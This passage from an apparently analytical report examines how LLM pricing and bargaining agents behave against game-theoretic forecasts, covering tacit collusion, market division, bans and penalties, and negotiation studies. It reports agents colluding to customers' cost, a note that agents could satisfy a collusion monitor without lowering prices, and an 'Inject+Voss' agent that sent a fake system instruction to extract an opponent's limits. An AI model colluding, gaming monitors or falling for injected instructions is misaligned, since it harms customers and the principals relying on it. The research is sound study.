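### Adding sellers and changing the benchmark

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets of three, four and five patient DeepSeek sellers. They report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but they used the two-seller competitive price, 1.47, for all three markets. Each market needs its own benchmark because the competitive price falls as sellers enter. The reported percentages are therefore too low, and the 3% doesn't show that five sellers are enough for competition.

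| | Two sellers | Three sellers | Four sellers | Five sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price reached** | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
| **Reported increase over 1.47** | 22% | 36% | 11% | 3% |
| **Competitive price for that number of sellers** | 1.473 | 1.370 | 1.331 | 1.312 |
| **Increase over that price** | 22% | 46% | 23% | 15% |
| **Approximate collusion index** | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

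When price increases are measured correctly, four sellers raised prices as much as two did, and five still overcharged by at least 15%. The true overcharge with five sellers is probably higher, because their prices never settled and Keppo and colleagues reported the lowest price in the final period instead of the average.

Theory predicts that each extra seller makes coordination harder. The index fell as expected from three sellers to five, and with four it was close to the 0.56 that Calvano and colleagues found for Q-learning. But it rose when a third seller joined the first two, and customers paid more. The three sellers settled at 2.00, the exact joint-monopoly price for three. Since they didn't know the demand formula, they may have chosen it because it is a round number. Collusion survived the third seller's entry, and the higher monopoly price made customers worse off.

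### Four vendors' models in one market

The equilibrium calculation does not depend on which company built the agents. In September 2026, Lee tested whether the company matters, using the cheapest models from four vendors: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. All had reasoning set as low as possible and received a shortened version of the profit prompt. Each market had four sellers, a competitive price of 1.331 and a joint-monopoly price of 2.054. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

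| Model used by all four sellers | Average price | Collusion index | How the 20 runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 1.91 | 0.79 | 17 near monopoly profit, 3 partly collusive |
| **Gemini** | 2.29 | 0.72 | 16 near monopoly profit, 4 priced far above monopoly |
| **DeepSeek** | 1.51 | 0.24 | 5 near monopoly profit, 5 partly collusive, 10 near competitive |
| **GPT** | 2.62 | −0.15 | 4 near monopoly profit, 14 priced far above monopoly, 2 below cost |

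Demand, costs, information and instructions were the same in every row, so the equilibrium forecast was also the same. Changing only the language model reduced the share of the extra monopoly profit captured in the market from 79% to zero.

The GPT sellers' prices drifted, in most runs to between 2.8 and 3.2, and never settled, so the negative index doesn't mean that the sellers competed. Their plans contained only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices, with no profit calculation, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Customers were slightly worse off on average than under a cartel, but this didn't benefit the sellers.

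In the four unusual Gemini runs, all the sellers opened at 3.00 and got stuck there. Each earned 0.034 a period, less than half the competitive profit, and could have earned about 0.54 by cutting to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00. Yet the agents described the outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium from which no firm had a reason to deviate. The threat of a return to competition can't sustain such a price, because competition would more than double everyone's profit.

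In every run, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Copies of a model can therefore share a focal point, as theorists suspected. Nobody could have derived these prices from the demand formula, but a forecaster could have found them by simulating a single period.

Lee's markets also varied in ways that no single equilibrium would predict. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

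### Why the seller that raises the price earns less

Lee then mixed the models, with two sellers using one model and two using another. Markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers had an average collusion index of 0.73, compared with 0.24 in all-DeepSeek markets. Gemini opened at a higher price than any other model and usually stopped cutting its price at a higher level, which kept prices up across the whole market.

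The DeepSeek sellers gained more from this than the Gemini sellers did. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. In the logit formula, a price six cents lower attracts e^(0.06/0.25) ≈ 1.27 times as many customers. DeepSeek's profit on each sale was 7% smaller, but with 27% more sales its total profit was about 18% higher. The DeepSeek sellers' profit index was 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers.

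Gemini could have closed the gap by matching the lower price, but it rarely reacted once the market had settled. When a rival newly undercut it, Gemini lowered its price in the next period 51% of the time during the first 30 periods, but only 22% of the time after that. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, and Claude earned more than Gemini. Claude's advantage over Gemini was small, since they earned the same in 14 of 20 runs. GPT earned less than all three. Unlike Gemini, it kept changing its price, but at the wrong time, and its price was often above its partner's just after the partner had cut.

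Lee explains the ranking of the three colluding models with the theory of price leadership. In a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and co-authors, a group of leading firms keeps the price high by limiting its own sales. The other firms accept that price and benefit from it while selling as much as they like. Gemini acts as the leader, although nobody assigned it that role.

The theory predicts the order correctly but not the size of the gap. A DeepSeek seller that cared only about current profit would have cut its price to about 1.51, not 1.79, and earned roughly 30% more as long as the others didn't respond, so the followers were also limiting their price cuts. Gemini also did better by leading than it would have by competing, since an index of 0.59 is well above zero. The ranking may not apply to every market. When each of the four sellers used a different model, Claude finished slightly ahead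 of DeepSeek, and all four earned close to the competitive profit or less.

### Whether mixing models lowers prices

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when agents differ, and suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use a variety of algorithms. Lee, however, found no significant overall difference between mixed and same-model markets, which had average indices of 0.31 and 0.40. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a market where firms choose quantities. According to Lee's summary, mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs.

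The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Keppo and colleagues mostly varied the sellers' goals and data, not their models. In their one test of two different language models, they paired the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek with a 14-billion-parameter version. This pair took more than twice as long to settle as two large models, but the price was almost the same (1.78 compared with 1.80). In a typical run, the larger model kept the price up at first, then settled at 1.75 while the smaller one stayed at 1.80. At those prices the larger model earned about 15% more than the smaller one, so a leader that later undercuts its follower can avoid the cost that Gemini bore.

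Keppo and colleagues also paired an LLM agent with a Q-learning algorithm, and prices never settled. The lowest price in the final period averaged 1.506 when the Q-learner's table was fixed and 1.583 when it kept learning. They attribute this to the Q-learner's inability to interpret the LLM agent's signals. But each Q-learner had trained against another Q-learner, and in earlier experiments, trained Q-learners also lost most of their collusive profit when paired with a new Q-learner. The low prices may therefore come from the change of partner. The study did not pair Q-learners from separate training runs, which would help test this.

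Lee's results suggest that a forecaster should ask which models are selling in the same market. Compared with the average of the partners' own markets, adding Gemini raised the index, while mixing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT lowered it. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep most markets from settling. The individual effects are uncertain, however, because most are not statistically significant after correcting for testing seven mixtures, and the index for Gemini with GPT was 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the next ten. The strongest evidence for diversity comes from the market with four different models, where the index was only 0.02. A policy of diversity might therefore work with four vendors but fail with certain pairs.

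### Dividing the market instead of raising the price

Sellers with several products can also collude by leaving one another's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studied two firms that each decide how much to make of two products. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity of that product the firms make. One firm makes the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

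In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheap product and 27 of the other. Both prices are 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444. If each makes only its cheap product, the best quantity is 60, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. A firm that returned to its rival's market for one round could earn 200 more. Under grim trigger, the division is therefore stable if

δ ≥ (2,000 − 1,800)/(2,000 − 1,444) = 0.36.

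With identical costs of 50, the threshold would be 0.69. Theory thus predicts that cost differences make a division easier to sustain.

Lin and colleagues paired each of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek with a copy of itself for 50 rounds, with no messages between the two. Many pairs divided the products between them. In one run with GPT-4.1, the division was complete and customers' surplus fell to 73% of its competitive level, close to the 67% that a full monopoly would give. A pair also divided the products in a run where the costs were 49 and 50.

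Once a firm left a market, it never came back. Lin and colleagues think the agents understood that returning would provoke retaliation, but an agent that had stopped experimenting would also stay away. Forcing one firm to return for a single round, as researchers did with price cuts in the Q-learning experiments, would show whether its rival retaliates.

Dividing the market also doesn't always harm customers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that agents in this game often produced more than a monopolist would. Firms commonly made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If two firms do this but favor different products, the total for each product is 85 and the price is 57.5, below the competitive price of 63.3. Each firm earns about 1,438, slightly less than in the one-shot equilibrium.

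Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues score collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' specialisation and each market's concentration exceed their equilibrium levels. By their formula, the 80-and-5 market counts as severe collusion, the highest level, even though customers pay less than under competition. A forecaster can therefore use their comparison of mixed and same-model pairs to predict what each firm will make, but not necessarily what customers will pay.

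### Sellers that rent the same model

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) offers a theory in which sellers collude because they take advice from the same model. The model has some built-in tendency to recommend high prices, and the temperature setting partly determines how closely its answers follow that tendency. When two sellers ask a reliable model, they usually get the same recommendation. If the vendor later retrains the model on the results, it learns from cases in which both sellers charged the same price.

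The grinder shops show how this can favour the high price. Let m be the chance that the other shop receives the same recommendation. On average, a shop earns 3,000m + 900(1 − m) if it charges $100 and 2,400m + 4,000(1 − m) if it charges $80. The high price looks better in the data once m exceeds 84%, although undercutting is still the best response in any given week. Cao and Hu prove more generally that competitive pricing is the only outcome below a critical level of reliability, and that a collusive outcome is also stable above it. With perfectly reliable answers, the market ends in full collusion unless the model starts with an extreme preference. Less frequent retraining makes collusion more predictable, because each update averages over more results.

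The identical opening prices in Lee's study support the idea that copies of a model share a preference. The claim that a shared model leads to more collusion has less support, since same-model markets were not reliably more collusive in either Lee's study or that of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. But neither study retrained its models on market outcomes, and Fish and colleagues kept their queries out of the vendors' training data, so none of these experiments tested the feedback that drives the theory. Forecasters can probably ignore that feedback over a few weeks, but not over several model generations.

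### Instructions not to collude

An owner worried about the law might tell the agent not to collude, but the 2026 experiments had mixed results on whether this works. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, the average price of two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost. Garra warned DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that someone was monitoring the market. The average price with the profit prompt fell from 1.730 to 1.582, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. In the quantity game, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a written ban on collusion and market division, and the average score fell only from 3.10 to 3.02.

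The choice of model probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because GPT-5-mini was also used in the quantity game. The task may matter more. An agent that sets a price can easily obey a ban by charging less, but one that chooses quantities may not recognise that making its cheapest product amounts to dividing a market, even if the ban mentions market division.

Equilibrium theory's prediction here depends on the agent's goal. A ban without penalties changes no payoff, so it should have no effect on an agent that only maximizes profit. But if the agent follows its prompt, the ban changes its goal, and the forecaster has to solve a different game. The ban clearly changed the GPT-5-mini sellers' goal, since at a price of 1.04 they earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. Few owners would keep such an instruction for long, and Keppo and colleagues point out that regulators may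 be unable to check whether they have kept it.

Penalties have clearer effects. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a program that monitored output, fined agents 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could also suspend them from the market. The average score fell to 1.82, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. But the program monitored much the same measures that determine the score, so the agents could have improved the score without lowering prices.

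Garra's experiment measured prices directly. A penalty that grew with past overcharging reduced the average price to 1.508, although the agents saw only their reduced profits, not the rule. In another version, Garra added a third seller that set prices at random around 1.47. The two LLM agents then charged 1.325, below the equilibrium price of about 1.38 that theory predicted for that market. Theory correctly predicted the direction of both changes, but their sizes are rough estimates because the experiment used one model and only seven runs per condition.

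## Testing the bargaining forecast on language models

In a bargain, one agent's mistake can lose the whole sale or leave its principal worse off than with no deal, whereas a shop's agent that sets too high a price still sells to some customers. A bargaining forecast therefore has to cover whether the agents agree, how long they take and who gets the surplus. Liang and Xu compared all three with a calculated equilibrium in 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents.

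### A supply contract with a calculated equilibrium

The agents negotiated the supply contract described earlier, in which only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Liang and Xu tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In the main experiment, both sides used the same model (self-play). The prompts included the payoff formulas, both sides' discount factors and an instruction to refuse any contract that would lose money, but not the equilibrium strategy.

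The agents agreed in 98.9% of these negotiations and created 95.4% of the possible surplus, before subtracting any losses from delay. Both figures are 100% in the equilibrium, so the theoretical forecast of total value was close. Poor contract terms account for 2.9 percentage points of the missing surplus, failed negotiations for 1.1 and loss-making contracts for 0.6.

The forecast of speed was much worse. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a predicted 1.25. At the discount factors in the prompts, this delay eliminated 21% to 34% of the possible surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were. Poor terms and failed deals brought the total loss to between 25% and 39%.

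Most real negotiations would lose far less to delay, because a round between two programs takes only seconds. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. When they removed discounting from the prompt, the agents took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39 and created about as much surplus. Losses from delay would become large if, for example, a manager had to approve every offer.

Liang and Xu trace the extra rounds to the sellers' opening offers, but these can't be the main cause, because negotiations took about as long when the buyer opened (2.97 rounds, compared with 2.99). The LLM sellers opened with an order of 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the efficient orders of 40 and 80, which suits neither type of buyer. In the equilibrium, sellers aim their first offer at high-demand buyers. Buyers' opening orders were close to efficient, averaging 77.8 units when demand was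 high and 41.6 when it was low, so the two sides were probably haggling over the payment.

Using better models may not bring the agents closer to the predicted speed. The three flagship models took 3.25 rounds and created 98.9% of the possible surplus, while the three weakest took 2.75 rounds and created 91.0%. However, giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason shortened its negotiations.

### Contracts that lose money

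An equilibrium forecast assumes that neither side accepts a deal worse than walking away. The three weakest models violated this assumption in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the flagships never. Nearly all of these cases came from two older models that don't reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini accepted or offered a loss-making contract in 36.2% of its self-play negotiations, and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Liang and Xu placed in the same tier but which does reason before answering.

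Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers, probably because their calculation is harder. A seller only has to multiply the order by its unit cost of $30. A buyer has to estimate how many units it will sell. If demand averages 40 units and the buyer orders 40, it will sell only about 36 on average, because it has leftover stock when demand is low and runs out when demand is high. At $60 per unit, its expected revenue is $2,161. A buyer that assumed it would sell all 40 would expect $2,400, might agree to pay $2,300, and would then lose $139 on average.

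A forecaster can therefore assume that recent reasoning models will usually stay within their limits in a contract like this one. For a weaker model, the forecaster should find out whether its owner runs a separate program that checks the profit before the agent accepts.

### Patience and the division of the surplus

The more patient side got more of the surplus, as Rubinstein's model predicts. The next table compares the buyer's share in the two most unequal conditions. The last column shows results from cross-play, in which the two sides use different models from among the three vendors' flagships.

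| Discount factors | Equilibrium forecast | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9** | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| **Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4** | 91% | 71% | 81% |

Theory predicts that reversing the two sides' patience would move the buyer's share by 78 points. It moved by 31 points in self-play and 35 in cross-play, about two-fifths of the predicted change. For all nine models, the division was closer to equal than predicted. This would happen if the agents were averse to unequal outcomes, or if they only partly accounted for the discount factors in their prompts. A forecaster could shrink the predicted change without deciding between these explanations, then check the correction at other levels of patience.

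Liang and Xu compared four factors that might explain variation in the buyer's share: patience, the buyer's demand, who proposed first and how advanced the model was. Together these explained only 15.4% of the variation. Patience alone explained 13.8%, which Liang and Xu report as 90% of the explained variation. The comparison left out the vendor, so the 90% figure doesn't show that patience matters more than whose model the agents use.

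The buyers' share of the surplus depended heavily on which vendor's models were used. In self-play, buyers got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The 30-point gap between OpenAI and Alibaba is about as large as the effect of swapping the two sides' levels of patience. Equilibrium theory doesn't explain the differences between vendors, because the costs, demand and instructions were the same. The vendors ranked in the same order when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive writing can't be the whole explanation. Liang and Xu expect the exact shares to change as vendors update their models.

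### Giving an agent a different patience from its principal's

A principal can get a better deal by putting a discount factor in its agent's prompt that differs from its own. Suppose a buyer's true discount factor is 0.7, the seller's is 0.9, and the buyer proposes first. An agent given the true figure gets 27% of the surplus. If the agent is given 0.9 instead, and the seller believes that figure, it gets 53%. The two sides still agree in the first round, so the buyer faces no delay from overstating its patience.

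By this reasoning, principals should always make their agents as patient as possible, but LLM agents don't agree in the first round, so a principal may lose from the delay. Liang and Xu tested discount factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and valued each result by how much the principal actually loses by waiting.

Sellers mostly behaved as theory suggests. When the principal's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers when the prompt gave 0.9. When the true discount factor was 0.9, all nine did best when the prompt gave 0.9.

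Buyers were harder to predict. With a true discount factor of 0.9, five of the nine models did better on average when the prompt made them less patient. GPT-4o-mini gained $278 per negotiation when the prompt set its discount factor to 0.7. Across all the models, less patient buyers settled in 3.09 rounds on average instead of 3.39, but at a discount factor of 0.9 that saves only about 3% of the deal's value. Most of the gain must have another cause, which the experiment doesn't identify.

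The average gain from choosing the best setting was smaller, about $75 for buyers and $18 for sellers when the true discount factor was 0.9. Some of that gain is luck, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. They also told each agent the other side's prompted patience. In a real negotiation, the other side might not know or believe that figure, and its principal could respond by changing its own agent's patience.

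### High openings and measured concessions

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer knew the seller's cost. Bergemann and colleagues hid each side's reservation price from the other and had five models from 2025 negotiate in every buyer-seller pairing. The seller always posted the first price. The next table covers the items for which a worthwhile deal was possible and averages each model's results over all five opponents, including a copy of itself.

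| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 got the largest share and had the highest deal rate both as buyer and as seller, although one might expect a tough bargainer to win better terms but lose more deals. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, the fastest rate of any seller.

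The coffee grinder example shows why opening high and then cutting the price can work. The grinder costs the shop $40 and is worth $120 to the customer. A seller that opens at twice its cost asks for $80 and can't get more than half the surplus, even if the customer accepts at once. A seller that follows o3's pattern opens at about $122, which the customer must refuse, but then drops to about $77. A customer who valued the grinder more might have accepted the first price. The seller loses little by opening high as long as the customer keeps talking and several rounds remain.

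Slow concessions hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro as a seller. It gave up only 43% of its remaining margin per round, the slowest rate of any seller, and had the lowest deal rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem as a buyer. It conceded fastest, ended talks soonest, and came last in both surplus and deals.

In the best-known equilibrium of the sealed-offer model, 44% of worthwhile deals fail. In the tournament, only about 6% failed, even though o3 heavily exaggerated its cost. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the tournament's reservation prices followed a different pattern from the model's. The agents also had up to ten rounds to retreat from an exaggerated offer, while the model allows only one.

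The tournament doesn't prove that high openings cause better results. It compared only five models, and o3 may also have been better at judging when to accept an offer. All five had prompts that recommended aggressive openings and gradual concessions, so o3 may have followed the advice more closely. A direct test would use one model and vary only its opening price.

### Warmth and dominance

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition at MIT in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini but differed in their instructions. In over 180,000 negotiations, they bargained over used furniture, rental contracts and employment contracts.

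The researchers, led by Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan, scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and separately for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One entrant told its agent to build rapport like a therapist and then use what it had learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. That agent did well on all the main measures. Another entrant told its agent to be ruthless and ignore fairness. That agent's opponents often walked away, and it struggled to gain much for itself.

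*The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, by Walsh, reports that warmth predicted more deals. Aggressive agents were more likely to end with no deal, though they sometimes got better terms when they reached one. In the sale of a used table, each extra point of warmth was associated with a gain of 12 cents across all negotiations, but a loss of 12 cents across those that ended in a deal. Warm agents accepted slightly worse prices but closed enough additional sales to come out ahead overall. In the sale of a used chair, each extra point of dominance was associated with 8 cents more per completed deal.

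These effects are weak. In the furniture sales, the two scores together explained well under 1% of the variation in agents' gains, so knowing only how warm a prompt was would barely help a forecaster predict the result of any one negotiation.

Bargaining models have no term for warmth because tone changes neither the price nor what either side loses by waiting. A customer who would pay up to $120 for a grinder should respond to an offer of $90 the same way whether the seller is charming or rude. Adding envy or guilt to the model doesn't help, since both depend on how the money is divided, and tone doesn't change that. A forecaster can account for tone only through its effect on the chance that talks break down. Suppose a cold agent gets 60% of the surplus in each deal it closes but closes only half its deals, while a warm one gets 45% and closes 80%. The cold agent averages 30% of the surplus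 and the warm one 36%. The deal rates have to come from experiments because the theory doesn't supply them.

Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even when its counterpart is cold. A model with outside options would predict this, since the weaker side has more to lose by leaving.

The associations found in the competition may not be causal. Every agent met every other agent, so easy opponents can't explain the results. But the entrants chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who wrote warmer ones may also have given clearer instructions or set more sensible limits. Adding a friendly paragraph to a random half of the prompts would separate the effect of warmth from the effects of these other differences.

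These results don't necessarily conflict with o3's success, because an agent can open with a high price without being cold. For example, it can politely ask for three times its cost and then make generous concessions.

Many bargaining models with private information assume that a player reveals its limit only when that is to its advantage. An agent called Inject+Voss used a tactic that broke this assumption. It sent its opponent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking it to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and promising that the answers would stay hidden. If an agent falls for this trick, the forecaster should instead solve a game in which the other side knows that agent's limit from the start.

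### What principals pass on through their instructions

Even people with the same goal write different instructions for their agents. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write prompts for agents that would buy and sell a used car. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a total surplus of $4,000. Participants wrote a prompt for each role, could test both as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents won.

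If both sides are equally skilled at bargaining, the Nash bargaining solution gives a price of $20,000 for every pair. Many outcomes did cluster at an equal split, but others clustered at zero, the payoff for both sides if they failed to agree. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same sale themselves, even though the agents were built on a shared model.

Measured characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of this variation in outcomes. The agents had no information about these people, so the differences could affect the negotiation only through the text of the prompts. Because some of the patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people, a forecaster can't assume that estimates from human negotiations apply to agents.

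Embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each prompt's wording, explained 63% of the variation. The writer's measured traits therefore did not predict most of what mattered in a prompt, and a forecaster learns much more from seeing the prompts than from knowing who wrote them. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency". They also found that more capable models made little difference to the results.

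Experiments that give every agent the same prompt leave out the effect of differences in prompts. Liang and Xu's buyer shares show how vendors differ under one set of instructions, but outcomes would probably vary more in a market where thousands of customers write their own.

### How the equilibrium forecast scored

In Liang and Xu's contract, the equilibrium forecast was within about five points of the actual levels of agreement and surplus, but the agents took more than twice as many rounds as predicted. Agreement was less common in the MIT competition, where between 63% and 75% of negotiations ended in a deal, depending on the scenario. A forecaster should therefore not assume that the 98.9% agreement rate in Liang and Xu's contract will hold for weaker models or for instructions written by amateurs.

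Theory correctly predicted the direction of patience's effect but did worse on two finer predictions. Rubinstein's model predicts that proposing first is worth about 8 points on average across the four pairs of discount factors that Liang and Xu used, but buyers who proposed first got only 1.3 points more than buyers who proposed second. The equilibrium also implies that high-demand buyers have the most reason to pose as low-demand buyers when they are impatient. Some high-demand buyers did use this tactic, but least when they were impatient.

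The forecast correctly predicted which of the two conditions would favour the buyer, but its predicted shares of the surplus were 20 to 27 points too extreme in self-play. It also did not predict that Alibaba's models would divide the surplus so differently from OpenAI's.

Theory was worst at predicting how much outcomes vary. The benchmark predicts one contract for each combination of patience, demand and first proposer, so repeated negotiations should end the same way. But about 85% of the variation in the buyer's share remained unexplained after Liang and Xu accounted for those conditions and the model's tier. Some of that variation comes from differences between vendors, and some from the randomness of each model's answers. A forecaster who needs a range of likely prices has to get it from simulation.

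### Why self-play does not forecast cross-play

Self-play is the easiest simulation to run because it needs only one model, but its results can be misleading when the other side uses a different model. The next table shows the buyer's share for each pairing of the three flagship models in Liang and Xu's experiments.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 38% | 54% | 59% |
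| **Gemini 3 Pro sells** | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66% | 79% | 91% |

When Qwen negotiates with itself, the buyer gets 91%. This could mean that Qwen is a strong buyer, a weak seller, or both. The other pairings show that it is both, since as a buyer it gets more than either rival from every seller, and as a seller it gives away more than either rival to every buyer. Gemini's even split with itself is just as ambiguous, because two strong bargainers or two weak ones can end up near 50%.

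Averages over different opponents can mislead too. As a buyer, Qwen always got more than Gemini against the same seller. Gemini, which Liang and Xu single out as the strongest model in cross-play, still had the higher buyer average there, 67% compared with Qwen's 60%, because its opponents included Qwen, the weakest seller, and Qwen's did not.

A simple rule estimates the buyer's share as its average share against all sellers, plus the average share that the seller concedes to all buyers, minus the overall average. The estimates are within three percentage points of every figure in the table. The rule also fits the pairings that Bergemann and colleagues report individually. For o3 buying from DeepSeek-V3, it gives 60% or 61%, and the actual share was 62%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash buying from o3, it gives 10%, and the actual share was 12%.

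The averages include the pairings they are used to reproduce, so this tests fit, not yet forecasting. If the fit holds for new pairings, a forecaster could try each model as buyer and seller against a few opponents and estimate the rest. Self-play can't measure a model's strength in each role separately. In the tournament, an o3 buyer got 13 points more from a DeepSeek seller than a DeepSeek buyer did. Someone choosing a buying agent from self-play results would still pick DeepSeek, because it got 49% when buying from itself, while o3 got only 32%.

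How often a model makes a loss-making deal also depends on its opponent. On the tournament items for which no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 2.3% of negotiations on average, but in 11.5% when the buyer was o3. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a separate study in which weaker selling agents earned up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents. A safety check in which a model negotiates only with copies of itself would have missed these effects.

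Negotiations with people need a separate test. *PieArena* (2026) uses cases from business-school negotiation courses and includes more than 25,000 negotiations by agents and 167 sessions with human participants. It separates self-play, cross-play and play between people and models, and ranks the models with a method that corrects for asymmetries in the experiments. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that its agents outperform trained Yale MBAs.

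That result makes it unsafe to assume that a person will bargain as well as an agent, but it doesn't predict the price of any particular sale. People may refuse a low offer out of resentment, and they are unlikely to be fooled by a message disguised as a system instruction. A shop whose agent will haggle with human customers therefore has to test it on people, even if it already knows how the agent performs against every leading model.

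## Combining simulation with equilibrium analysis

When Liang and Xu's flagship models negotiated, the buyer got between 38% and 91% of the surplus, depending on which model each side used. Suppose both principals see those results and can switch models freely. The buyer does best with Qwen3-Max whatever the seller uses, and a seller facing Qwen3-Max does best with GPT-5.2. That pairing gives the buyer 59%, which matches none of the self-play results. Finding the pairing that the principals would settle on required an equilibrium calculation based on the simulated shares.

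Equilibrium analysis requires payoffs, and nobody knows what one agent will earn against another until someone runs them. A simulation can measure those payoffs, but it keeps the agents fixed, while owners who see the results have a reason to change their models and prompts. Equilibrium analysis can account for such changes, which a forecaster can often ignore when predicting next month's prices but not next year's.

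### Building and solving a payoff table

Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates a game's payoffs by simulation and then solves the estimated game for its equilibria. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace it to work from around 2000. In 2002, William Walsh and colleagues, a group based at IBM, published the first paper to argue explicitly for this approach, using pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents. Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan then developed it under its present name. For two firms choosing AI agents, the steps are:

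1. List the candidate agents. Each candidate is a complete package of model, prompt, memory and tools.
2. Run every pairing many times in the sandbox, including each candidate against a copy of itself.
3. Enter each firm's average profit in a payoff table.
4. Solve the table for its equilibria, treating the choice of agent as a single move.
5. Search for a new candidate that earns more against the equilibrium agents than they earn against each other.
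6. Add any such candidate, run its pairings and solve again. Stop when the search finds nothing better or the budget runs out.

The table grows quickly as sellers are added. With ten candidates, it has 55 combinations for two interchangeable sellers and 715 for four. Checking one suspected equilibrium takes far fewer. If all four sellers use the same candidate, the forecaster needs only that combination and the nine in which one seller switches.

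Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder always offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of its purchases. In 10,000 simulations of each combination, a bidder earned 51.5 on average when all three offered 30%. A bidder who alone switched to 50% earned 44.2, and one who alone switched to 70% earned 28.9. Offering 30% was therefore an equilibrium, and the only one in which each bidder sticks to one percentage. It remained an equilibrium when 40% was tested, because a bidder offering 40% against two at 30% earned 50.5. The obvious next candidate is 20%, because 30% was the lowest percentage tested.

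### Two firms choosing a prompt

In an invented example, two firms sell competing products through agents built on the same model. Each firm gives its agent one of two prompts, "protect profit" or "undercut". The forecaster simulates each pairing of prompts and finds these average weekly profits, in thousands of dollars.

| | Firm B: protect profit | Firm B: undercut |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A: protect profit** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 11 |
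| **Firm A: undercut** | A earns 11, B earns 6 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

A simulation in which both firms use the "protect profit" prompt would forecast high prices and a profit of 10 each. But if firm B keeps that prompt, firm A can earn 11 by switching to "undercut". If firm B undercuts, firm A earns 7 by undercutting too, compared with 6 if it doesn't. When each owner can choose its prompt, the only equilibrium is for both to undercut and earn 7, so the forecast of high prices no longer holds.

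The agents in the first cell may still be colluding, in the sense that each would punish a price cut by the other. But the table shows that an owner gains by replacing such an agent. A forecaster who studied only how the agents react to each other's prices would miss this incentive.

### How many runs the table needs

The equilibrium depends on a gain of 1 from switching, and the forecaster has only an estimate of that gain. Suppose profit varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3, and each cell has 20 runs. The standard error of the difference between two cells is

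√(3²/20 + 3²/20) ≈ 0.95.

A 95% interval around an estimated gain of 1 runs from about −0.9 to 2.9, so switching could still lose money. The interval excludes zero once each cell has about 70 runs.

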